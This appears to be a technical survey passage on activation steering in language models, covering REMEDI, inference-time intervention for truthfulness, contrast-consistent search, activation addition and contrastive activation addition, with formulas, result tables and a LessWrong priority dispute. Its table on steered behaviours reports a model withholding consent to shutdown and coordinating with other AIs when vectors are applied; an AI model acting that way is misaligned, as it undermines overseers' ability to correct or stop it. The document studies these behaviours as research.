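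Hernandez, Li and Andreas published *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* in April 2023, a month before the first post on activation addition. Their method, REMEDI, edits the residual stream of a model processing ordinary text to change the properties the model attributes to a person or thing. They tested it mainly on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the attribute is "plays the oboe". REMEDI runs the model on the attribute, averages the resulting activations, and uses them to change the activation of "John" at one layer:

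z = h(John) + W·h(plays the oboe) + b

Hernandez and colleagues learn the matrix W and the vector b by gradient descent on thousands of examples, so that the edited model gives high probability to a fitting continuation, such as "the concert hall". A penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

One test prompted GPT-J with a sentence from a person's biography and measured how often it picked that person's occupation from 28 options. Its accuracy was 55%. When REMEDI added a vector encoding the same sentence to the activation of the person's name, accuracy rose to 71%. With the biography removed from the prompt, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%, so the vector could largely replace the text.

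REMEDI needs gradients only while learning W and b. After that, computing the vector for a new attribute takes one forward pass on a few English words. If W were a multiple of the identity matrix and b were zero, the formula would add a scaled copy of the attribute's activation to John's, which is roughly activation addition with one prompt instead of two.

### Inference-time intervention, step by step

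Kenneth Li was the first author of both the Othello-GPT paper and the June 2023 paper on inference-time intervention. The later method keeps the probes but uses them mainly to decide where to make the edit. Li and colleagues had noticed that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers, and they wanted to close that gap.

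1. They start with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gives 5,918 question-answer pairs with a label.
2. They run the model on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, they train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, reaches 83.3%.
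4. They keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. After trying a range of values, they settled on K = 48, out of 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B.
5. For each of these heads, they take the direction θ from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, which worked better than the probe's own weights. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
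6. While the model writes an answer, they add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, and repeat this at every new token. They settled on α = 15.

The attention part of a layer then computes

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕx) + ασₕθₕ)

where the sum runs over the heads. Pₕ converts the residual stream x into the smaller vector that head h works with, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ converts the result back to full size. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero.

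A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head's activation far outside its usual range along θ. Steering fewer than 5% of the heads presumably limits the disruption.

Because Qₕ is a matrix multiplication, one can take the added term out of the brackets, which gives αΣₕσₕQₕθₕ. Li and colleagues can store this constant vector in a layer's bias, so their edit to the heads amounts to a fixed edit to the residual stream. The heads still matter because Li and colleagues use them to build the vector.

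### Truthfulness, helpfulness and transfer

TruthfulQA uses two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to score answers for truth and informativeness. Without the second score, a model could get full marks by always replying "I have no comment." The headline result is the product of the two scores, which rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The last column below gives the share of informative answers, calculated by dividing this product by the truth score.

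| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 97% → 94% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

Alpaca became twice as truthful and stayed almost as informative. Vicuna, another instruction-following version of LLaMA, became the most truthful of the three but gave uninformative answers more than twice as often as before. Raising α further produces more replies of "I have no comment", so the combined score rises at first and then falls. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or about getting an answer.

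The edit also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubled its perplexity, and Alpaca's rose from 2.56 to 2.92.

For plain LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than the edit. With 5% of the questions available to each method, prompting scored 49.5% and the edit 43.5%. Using both scored 51.4%.

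A direction found on TruthfulQA might reflect the style of that benchmark's answers more than truth in general. Li and colleagues therefore applied the same vectors and settings to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. These gains are modest, and all three tests compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, which is easier than writing a true one. GPT-4 had generated the false answers for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Still, a vector that reflected only the style of TruthfulQA's answers would have been unlikely to help on all three.

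Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting heads helped. They compared it with editing every head, and with training one probe on all the heads together and editing the individual activation values it weighted most. Each method used the α that worked best for it.

| What they edited in LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% | 0 |
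| All heads | 35.4% | 0.08 |
| Individual numbers across heads | 39.2% | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Selecting whole heads gave the best score and changed the model's predictions on unrelated text far less than selecting individual numbers did. Editing all heads changed those predictions least, but only because its best α was weak, at 5. The comparison supports selecting heads over editing all of them. It doesn't show whether heads are a better place to look for a direction than the residual stream, because it doesn't include a direction computed from the residual stream.

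### What was new about the place

Researchers were already editing the residual stream before May 2023. Brown and colleagues had apparently done it in 2020. Subramani and colleagues; Li, Hopkins and colleagues; and Hernandez and colleagues had certainly done it by April 2023. Activation addition edits the residual stream in nearly the same place as Subramani and colleagues did, at one layer of a GPT-2 model and at the start of the text.

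The safety researchers did not really claim that adding a vector to the residual stream was new. Turner and colleagues base their claim of novelty on finding the vector with forward passes. Li and colleagues trace the idea of changing activations back to Plug and Play Language Models, and they contrast their own edit with the Othello-GPT and REMEDI edits because those worked on the residual stream.

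The selection of heads has a better claim to being new. No earlier edit to language models had ranked parts of the network by how well a probe could read a concept from them, then added a difference of means only in the best ones. Each ingredient had a precedent, and the 2015 experiment that removed windows from generated bedrooms had already used a linear probe to choose which feature maps to switch off. The combination was new, and the comparison with editing all heads suggests that it was useful, but the underlying operation was still adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, which was not new.

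The methods differ most in which tokens they edit.

| Edit | Tokens | How the change is found |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron | Every step | One unit, set by hand |
| Plug and Play Language Models | Stored past tokens, again at each new token | Gradients during writing |
| Neural Programming Interfaces | A window of tokens | A trained network |
| Subramani and colleagues | First token or every token | Gradient descent for each sentence |
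| Othello-GPT, original edit | Latest token | Gradients through a probe |
| REMEDI | The token that names a person or thing | A trained matrix, applied to a description |
| Inference-time intervention | Every new token | Difference of means in selected heads |

Which tokens to edit depends partly on the purpose of the edit. If the edit adds the fact that John plays the oboe, it should apply to the token "John", since editing every token could attribute the fact to everyone in the text. Truthfulness is a property of the whole answer, so it is natural to edit each token as the model writes it.

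A vector added only to the first token can influence later words only if attention heads carry its effects forward, whereas a vector added to the latest token acts directly on the prediction of the next word. Subramani and colleagues found that adding a vector to the first token alone was nearly always enough to reproduce a sentence of up to 128 words. But they had trained each vector to work from that position, so the result doesn't show that the first token is enough for open-ended text. Vectors taken from the model's ordinary activations have had no such training. The five safety-motivated methods differ in which tokens they edit.

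## Contrasting prompts as the source of a direction

Most of the directions described so far came from examples that somebody had already sorted, such as faces with and without glasses or true and false answers. In activation addition, the user writes two short prompts instead. She still has to decide which prompt represents the property, but she doesn't need a labelled dataset, and she can try any concept she can put into words.

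Pairs of contrasting prompts had already appeared a few months earlier, in a method for detecting whether a statement is true.

### Answering every question both ways

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using true/false labels. Their safety concern was that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that people can't detect, in which case nobody can supply correct labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps.

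1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true, but the method doesn't use the information about which.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
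4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5.

Step 3 removes exactly what a difference of means would keep. The two versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so suppose, as a simplification, that the difference between their activations is

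d = y + s·t

where y is the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", t is the truth direction, and s is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. When each answer is correct half the time, s averages zero and the average of all the differences is just y. Subtracting it leaves t or −t for each question. These remainders average zero, so a second round of averaging would find nothing. The researcher needs a rule that looks for variation instead.

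Principal component analysis is such a rule, and it does nearly as well as the probe. Across five models and ten datasets, accuracy was 71.2% for contrast-consistent search, 70.1% for the top principal component of the paired differences, 67.2% for asking the models directly (after correcting for bias towards one answer), and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs rather than the special loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote the search as an eigenvalue problem, the same kind of calculation used to find principal components, and got similar accuracy.

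The direction was also fairly robust to misleading text. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The method is not fully unsupervised, despite its title. It can't tell which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. They also balanced the labels in their datasets. If "Yes" were correct for 90% of the questions, s would average 0.8, and subtracting the average would leave 0.2t for most questions and −1.8t for the rest. The variance along t would fall from 1 to 0.36, so another feature could more easily dominate. A post from August 2023, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, confirmed that imbalance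 can damage the method. Even with balanced labels, the most prominent difference left after step 3 may be something other than knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

Burns and colleagues used their direction only to read answers out of the activations. They didn't add it back to change what the model wrote.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

Activation addition does add the difference back, and it gets by with one pair. Turner and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

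1. Write a prompt for the property and one for its opposite, and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model once on each and record the residual stream entering layer l, which gives h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract one from the other, token by token, and multiply by a coefficient c. The result is c(h₊ − h₋).
4. Run the model on the user's own prompt as far as layer l, add this result to the first token positions, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

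In the best-known example, the prompts are "Love" and "Hate", l is 6 and c is 5. Given the text "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally went on to call the person the most disgusting thing it had ever seen. With the edit, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The steering vector is a short list of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. GPT-2's software puts the same marker at the start of every text, so the first vector is zero and the edit begins at the first word of the user's prompt. In this example that word is "I", which is edited only because it occupies the same position as "Love" in the steering prompt. Attention heads carry the effect to later words.

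These edits are large. With a coefficient of 10, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to. Random vectors of the same length left GPT-2-XL about as coherent as before and didn't make its output angry, so the vector's direction evidently determines how it changes the text.

Turner and colleagues tested whether the edit merely adds an extra word to the prompt. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference before layer 20. This had little or no effect on how angry the output was, but activations taken from before layer 2 sometimes made the text angrier. The steering vector therefore depends on computation that the model performs on the prompts, and arithmetic on raw word vectors, as in the analogy work of 2013, would not have been enough.

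Activation addition closely resembles the analogy work in that it relies on a single difference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers often use "difference of means" loosely for this whole group of methods, although activation addition doesn't average anything. As in the toy example, a single pair can mix unrelated traits into the vector. Small changes to the prompts can also matter a lot. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the vector from the same words in lower case had little effect, even though it was of similar length.

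### Weddings, anger and an imaginary mare

In the most systematic demonstration, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL toward the topic of weddings. They gave it the text "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 200 continuations of 40 tokens for each of the model's 48 layers, steering at one layer at a time with a coefficient of 1. They counted a continuation as a success if it contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "married". About 2% of unsteered continuations did. Steering at the first layer raised the rate, steering at layer 6 raised it most, to over 90%, and the effect declined at later layers.

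The jump from 2% to over 90% is large, but one wedding-related word in 40 tokens is easy to produce, and the sweep covered only one opening sentence. The researchers also subtracted an empty prompt, rather than an opposite one, from "weddings", so the sweep is better evidence for adding activations than for contrasting two concepts.

Two further tests checked whether the wedding vector affected only text related to weddings. On 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings, the vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting text with many wedding words and about as good as before at predicting unrelated text. On ConceptNet, a set of general-knowledge questions, the vector made almost no difference.

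A better demonstration of contrast used the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gave a vector that made GPT-2-XL bring up weddings, even though both prompts mention them. Turner and colleagues conclude that the method works above the level of individual tokens. They also point out that neither prompt is an example of the output they want. The prompts state a preference, and the direction comes from the model's activations on them. Earlier steering methods used examples of the desired text or, in REMEDI, a description passed through a trained matrix.

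The failures were also varied. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French and didn't find one. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" led the model to write, in English, that "the 'appelle' is a mare." A vector meant to make the model write a set phrase after the word "goose" produced gibberish, so the method could push a topic or a mood but couldn't make the model follow a conditional instruction. Adding "Love" at a coefficient of 10 without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text.

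It was also hard to predict which coefficient would work. One wedding vector ruined the text at a coefficient of 100, whereas "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Moving a wedding vector from the start of the prompt to its end raised the average number of wedding words per continuation from 0.70 to 0.87, but often broke the grammar where the continuation began. The published samples were mostly the best of three, so typical results were somewhat worse than these.

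This is good evidence that the technique can work, but rather weak evidence about how often it does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that users have to search for suitable prompts, a layer and a coefficient, which makes the method less convenient than ordinary prompting.

### The same question with two answers

Panickssery and colleagues attribute some of these problems to using a single pair of prompts. Their method, contrastive activation addition, uses hundreds of multiple-choice questions instead. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse. Option A matches the behaviour of interest, corrigibility, which means willingness to let people correct or change the model.

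The researchers turn each question into two prompts that are identical except for the last letter. They run the model on both and record the residual stream at that letter. For N questions p₁ to p_N, with matching letters cᵢ⁺ and opposite letters cᵢ⁻, the vector for layer L is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

where a_L is the activation at layer L. They rescale the vectors so that those for different behaviours have the same length, and add a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

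The researchers could look for corrigibility at a single letter because the model has processed the question and both options by the time it reaches that letter, so "A" also stands for consenting. When they let Llama 2 Chat continue from one of the letters, it typically justified that answer.

The activation also encodes the letter itself, the same problem Burns and colleagues had with "Yes" and "No". They didn't know which answers were true, so they removed the average difference and searched the remaining variation. Panickssery and colleagues know which answer matches the behaviour, so they can subtract in a consistent order and keep the average. If A is the matching answer in half of the questions, half of the differences contain "A minus B" and half contain "B minus A", so the letters cancel. Unlike the earlier method, this one needs labels, because somebody has to decide which option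 shows the behaviour.

The experiments covered seven behaviours, with 290 to 1,000 questions for each vector and 50 more for testing. Most of the questions came from datasets that Anthropic had published for evaluating language models, and GPT-4 wrote those on hallucination and refusal. The table shows results with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added, using layer 13 and a multiplier of 1 for steering. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer matching the behaviour. The open-ended figures are GPT-4's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how strongly the 7-billion-parameter version's responses showed the behaviour.

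| Behaviour | Multiple choice: subtract / none / add | Open-ended: subtract / none / add |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
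| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector increases the behaviour on the multiple-choice test and subtracting it reduces the behaviour. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, falls slightly even when the researchers add its vector. In open-ended answers, sycophancy responds as intended, but refusal hardly changes, and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs raises the coordination score. The paper's summary claim that adding and subtracting work for all seven behaviours is too strong for these settings.

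The label "survival instinct" is misleading, because GPT-4 is instructed to give the highest score to a model that is comfortable with being switched off. In the published examples, adding the vector makes the model invite the user to unplug it, and subtracting the vector makes it withhold consent.

Some of these changes are large, notably for corrigibility and immediate reward. They also appear when the model writes free text instead of choosing a letter, so the vectors probably capture more than a way of answering multiple-choice questions. Vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2, before chat training, also steered the chat version to some extent, especially between layers 10 and 15.

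Panickssery and colleagues claim fairly modest differences from earlier methods. Their method differs from activation addition in using more prompt pairs and editing every token after the prompt. Unlike inference-time intervention, it works on the residual stream without a search for attention heads, and they test it on more behaviours. They note that Zou and colleagues also tried the difference of means. Relative to that work, they contribute a question format in which the paired prompts differ by only one token, and they focus on steering rather than detection.

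None of these differences is a new operation. Panickssery and colleagues averaged their pairs using the earlier formula for the smile vector, with multiple-choice answers in place of faces. Their main contributions were a well-designed source of data and evidence that the formula worked on behaviours that matter for safety. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses this formula to build its own steering vectors, as the simpler and better-supported method.

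### What pairing contributes

The formula makes the pairs look essential, but subtracting the two group averages gives the same vector. Call the activations with the behaviour a₁ to a_N and those without it b₁ to b_N. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ

Shuffling the pairs, so that a question about slang goes with an answer about cake, gives exactly the same vector as long as each activation appears in exactly one pair. This requires the two groups to be the same size.

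Pairing must therefore help earlier, when the researcher collects the texts. If both groups contain the same questions, anything that depends only on the question cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. With different questions, the averages will also differ by chance, and that difference ends up in the steering vector.

The size of this benefit follows from a standard formula. Along any given direction, the variance of the estimated difference is

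(Var(a) + Var(b) − 2·Cov(a, b)) / N

where the covariance measures how far the two activations in a pair rise and fall together. With unrelated texts it is zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) derives the same saving, 2/N times the covariance, for a different problem, comparing two systems by human ratings. If both variances are 1 and the correlation within pairs is 0.9, matching cuts the variance from 2/N to 0.2/N. A hundred matched pairs would then be as precise as a thousand unmatched texts in each group. The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, but prompts that share everything except the last letter should have highly correlated activations.

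As with the smile vector, if another trait changes along with the concept in every pair, neither matching nor more data of the same kind removes it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for age contrast "a young woman" with "a old man", the vector changes gender as well as age.

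Researchers differ widely in how closely they match the two prompts in a pair. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses closely matched pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects in place of the chef. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much looser match for formality. It contrasts a request for a professional email on quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter, so the prompts also differ in medium and reader. The stricter format has a weakness too, because every emotion pair ends in the same two words and averaging can't separate the emotion from the words "happy" and "sad". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem when the letter of the answer that shows the target behavior varies between questions.

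Pairs also let the researcher check the vector, which two group averages don't allow. One vector can represent all the individual differences if they point in similar directions, but if they scatter or contradict one another, their average may describe none of them well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked less well on datasets where the differences were scattered, while changing the format of the prompts had little effect. How consistently the model represents a behaviour may therefore matter more than the exact wording of the pairs.

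The number of pairs required also depends on the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed vectors from random subsets of the pairs and compared each one with the vector from all 500. Similarity generally rose with subset size, but much faster for some datasets than for others. The test can't show that 500 pairs are enough, because the vector from all 500 is itself the reference. The paper used 250 pairs by default.

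*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) makes the case for the average more formal. It proves that the mean difference is the single vector v that minimises the average of ‖a − b − v‖², where a is an activation with the behaviour and b is its partner without it. This holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means, because an average minimises squared error. The theorem doesn't show that the model will write better text when v is added to its activations.

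Other rules for computing a direction depend on which prompts are paired. Shuffling the pairs would change the principal component of the differences. It would also change the loss in Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search, which requires two answers to the same question. Pairing is therefore essential to that method and to representation engineering, whereas in contrastive activation addition it is a good way to collect data.

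### Subtracting ordinary text

Some concepts have no obvious opposite with which to form a pair. It is hard to say what the opposite of fantasy fiction would be. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, replaced the opposite with a sample of general text:

v = mean(target texts) − mean(general text)

The second term is necessary because a language model's activations share a large offset from zero, so the average over any set of texts includes that offset. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as αf + b + noise, where f is the feature they want and b is the offset. Averaging over many target texts removes most of the noise, and subtracting the average of general text removes b.

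The words most aligned with each vector in GPT-2-XL show the effect of the subtraction. Without it, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all had the same top five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and those for sport included "victorious" and "cheering".

The subtraction also improved vectors that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding a centred task vector to GPT-J gave an average accuracy of 45.7% on six tasks, compared with 29.2% for the uncentred vector. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and translation from English to French, and centring didn't help at some layers. In a test on toxic comments, a centred vector from a set of loving texts made GPT-2 Small's output more positive and less toxic than the "Love" minus "Hate" vector did.

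Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that activation addition may implicitly centre its vectors. If the activations for "Love" and "Hate" both contain the offset b, subtracting one from the other removes it. This would help to explain why "Love" alone worked badly, and why an empty prompt was enough of a contrast for "weddings". On this view, the second prompt removes what all texts have in common, which almost any text can do, and specifies the other end of the concept, which requires a prompt with the opposite meaning.

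Mean-centring is closer to the older arithmetic than it looks. Suppose that a fraction p of general text has the property, and that the target texts are typical of that fraction. Then

mean(target) − mean(general) = (1 − p)·(mean(with) − mean(without))

This is a shorter version of the ordinary difference of means, so a larger coefficient would give the same edit. In practice the target texts may not be typical. GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts, for example, so their vector may include some of that model's style. Jorgensen and colleagues say that earlier work, which improved word embeddings by subtracting their mean, directly inspired the method. Their contribution was to show that centring makes a practical difference to steering and that one can steer without an opposite.

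### Letting a model write the prompts

Researchers increasingly use language models to write contrasting prompts, because writing hundreds of them by hand is tedious. Panickssery and colleagues already used GPT-4 for two of their seven datasets. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors automated the process for character traits such as malice and sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user supplies only a plain-language description of the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the means of two groups of activations.

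The model answers the same questions under contrasting instructions. For the trait "evil", one pair of system prompts printed in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model to show malice in one version and to be ethical and helpful in the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models without chat training, uses five pairs of instructions and 20 questions for each trait, enough for 100 combinations on each side. Varying the questions should average out their content. But if the instruction to be helpful appears on only one side of every pair, the vector for evil may also include some unhelpfulness.

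The new part of persona vectors is that a user can get a vector from a description without writing the contrasting pairs herself. This combines the idea behind activation addition, specifying a direction in ordinary language, with the averaging used in contrastive activation addition. The arithmetic is unchanged, and Zou and colleagues had already contrasted opposite instructions in 2023.

Automatically written pairs still need checking. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of word lists for each contrast, and a series of filters left only about 165. The researchers had to switch off one filter for behaviours such as honesty because it rejected useful words like "truthful". The image-generation work that warned about mixing age with gender uses a prompt to request balanced pairs from the language model, which applies White's remedy for the smile vector.

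Paired passages don't always produce a steering vector that works. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built steering vectors for 58 concepts, using 64 pairs of passages written by Claude Opus 4.8 for each. It left out one concept, xylophones, because the vector didn't make the model talk about them.

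## Averages in place of training

In their first post on activation addition, published in May 2023, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. They claimed to be the first to do it without machine optimisation, meaning gradient descent or any similar procedure that improves a vector step by step. This is the strongest explicit claim of novelty made for any of the five methods, and it is specific enough to check. The closest precedents, the vectors of Subramani and colleagues and the REMEDI edits, both relied on gradient descent.

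Shen and colleagues had already used averages to steer text in autoencoders, but they edited a single code for the whole sentence. The 2023 methods' claim to novelty is that they used averages to edit the residual stream of an ordinary language model.

### From a maze to GPT-2

Turner's team had already tried the idea on another kind of network. In early 2023 they were studying a convolutional network, a type often used for images, that had learned to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They recorded its activations with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made the mouse ignore the cheese. Adding another vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner. The two edits worked together, and neither required further training.

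The maze network doesn't contradict the claim, because it isn't a language model. But the team had already used the arithmetic on that network before bringing it to GPT-2, so the new part was trying it on a language model.

At least one other group also took a vector directly from a forward pass. Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that when a language model recalls the capital of Poland, one of its layers adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in an unrelated context, it turned "China" into "Beijing". Turner's team cited the work as parallel to their own.

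Inference-time intervention followed in June. Turner and colleagues call it an independent development, and Li and colleagues cite the May post among earlier work, so neither group disputes the order. Inference-time intervention involves some optimisation because it uses trained probes to select attention heads, but its vectors are differences of means.

In the August 2023 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues listed activation addition as the only method in its category. In a revised version, they put inference-time intervention in the same row of their table of earlier work and say that both methods compute a vector directly, while others search for one. The grouping is fair, although the row's label, "Differences between prompt pairs", doesn't quite fit a method that uses true and false answers.

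The team also dropped "Without Optimization" from the paper's title, though they still say in the text that they use no optimization. Gavin Leech, a co-author, keeps a copy under the old name, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The summary there describes activation addition as "the first?" alignment method to need neither training data nor gradient descent. The question mark seems appropriate because, although the claim probably holds for steering a language model's general style or topic, other researchers reached much the same idea within weeks.

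### The dispute on LessWrong

The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish early results, and some readers doubted that its method was new. The user Dan H asked how it differed from task arithmetic, a 2022 method that adds and subtracts a model's weights. Another user, jsteinhardt, had assumed that the two were basically the same, and then wrote a longer comment with a more general objection, comparing activation addition with earlier work in three respects.

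1. A researcher can find a direction by learning it or by averaging, and averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent.
2. She can change activations or weights, and an idea that works for one usually works for the other.
3. The model can handle language or images. Most earlier work was on images, but the methods look broadly similar.

On this view, Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas to a use case" that interested them. jsteinhardt thought that presenting activation additions as a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers, but in the same comment praised the post as much more thorough than most on the forum and agreed that it cited most of the relevant work.

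Turner's team had already replied to the question about task arithmetic, saying that their work was very different because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and changes the weights, whereas they leave the weights alone and add a vector during the forward pass. Another participant defended them on efficiency, arguing that a weight vector takes many backward passes over a lot of data, while an activation vector takes a forward pass on a tiny amount. Dan H asked whether the more efficient method also performed worse. Turner replied to the longer comment by thanking jsteinhardt and saying that it would probably improve the paper, but left the specific points for later.

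Even if all three comparisons are right, they show only that the operation was not new. The combination could still be new, and nobody had shown that it would work on GPT-2. The comparisons are worth testing because each one helps show how much a researcher could have predicted from earlier work.

### When averaging is a gradient step

The comparison between averaging and gradient descent is a mathematical claim, and under certain conditions it is exactly right.

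Take N activations x₁ to x_N, half of them from texts with some property (y = 1) and half from texts without it (y = 0). A logistic regression probe with weights θ and a constant b gives each activation a probability of having the property:

pᵢ = sigmoid(θ·xᵢ + b)

Training raises the average log-probability of the correct labels. The gradient of that average with respect to θ is

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

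If θ and b start at zero, every pᵢ is ½. The factor yᵢ − pᵢ is then ½ for texts with the property and −½ for the others, and the gradient becomes

¼·(mean(with) − mean(without))

The first step of training points exactly along the difference of means. The step size affects only the vector's length, which a researcher adjusts anyway through the coefficient.

The groups have to be the same size. If a fraction q of the texts has the property, the first step from zero follows

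q(1 − q)·(mean(with) − mean(without)) + (q − ½)·mean(all)

The extra term is a problem because a language model's activations share a large offset, which mean(all) includes. Li and colleagues report that TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so q is about 0.44 and the step would include −0.06 times mean(all). Starting b at log(q/(1 − q)) instead of zero makes every initial pᵢ equal to q, which removes the extra term for any balance of labels.

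Training usually continues past the first step, and the probe's direction soon diverges from the difference of means. In the toy example, the friendly texts were (3,1) and (5,3) and the neutral ones (0,1) and (2,3), where the first number is friendliness and the second is formality. With a step size of 1, the first step gives θ = (0.75, 0), a quarter of the difference of means, which points purely towards friendliness. The second step takes θ to about (0.44, −0.70), so the probe now gives more weight to informality than to friendliness. With enough steps, its direction approaches (1, −1), the widest-margin direction.

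More training doesn't always change the direction. If each group forms a bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same covariance matrix C, a fully trained probe on plenty of data points along

C⁻¹·(mean(with) − mean(without))

The trained probe points along the difference of means if the activations vary equally and independently along every axis. Suppose instead that the means differ by (2, 2), with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The probe then points along (2, 0.5), giving the second axis a quarter of the weight because its noise makes it less reliable for detection. But a researcher still needs to add (2, 2) to move an average text from one group to the other, however noisy the second axis is.

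Subtraction and training differ little when there is only a single pair, as in the original form of activation addition. The direction that best separates two points runs along the line between them, so a widest-margin classifier would find the same direction as subtraction.

### Whose gradient it is

The derivation supports jsteinhardt's comparison, but for a different kind of training from the one Turner's team had in mind. The gradient above is taken with respect to the probe's parameters. A researcher can save the language model's activations to a file and train the probe on that file, without a backward pass through the language model.

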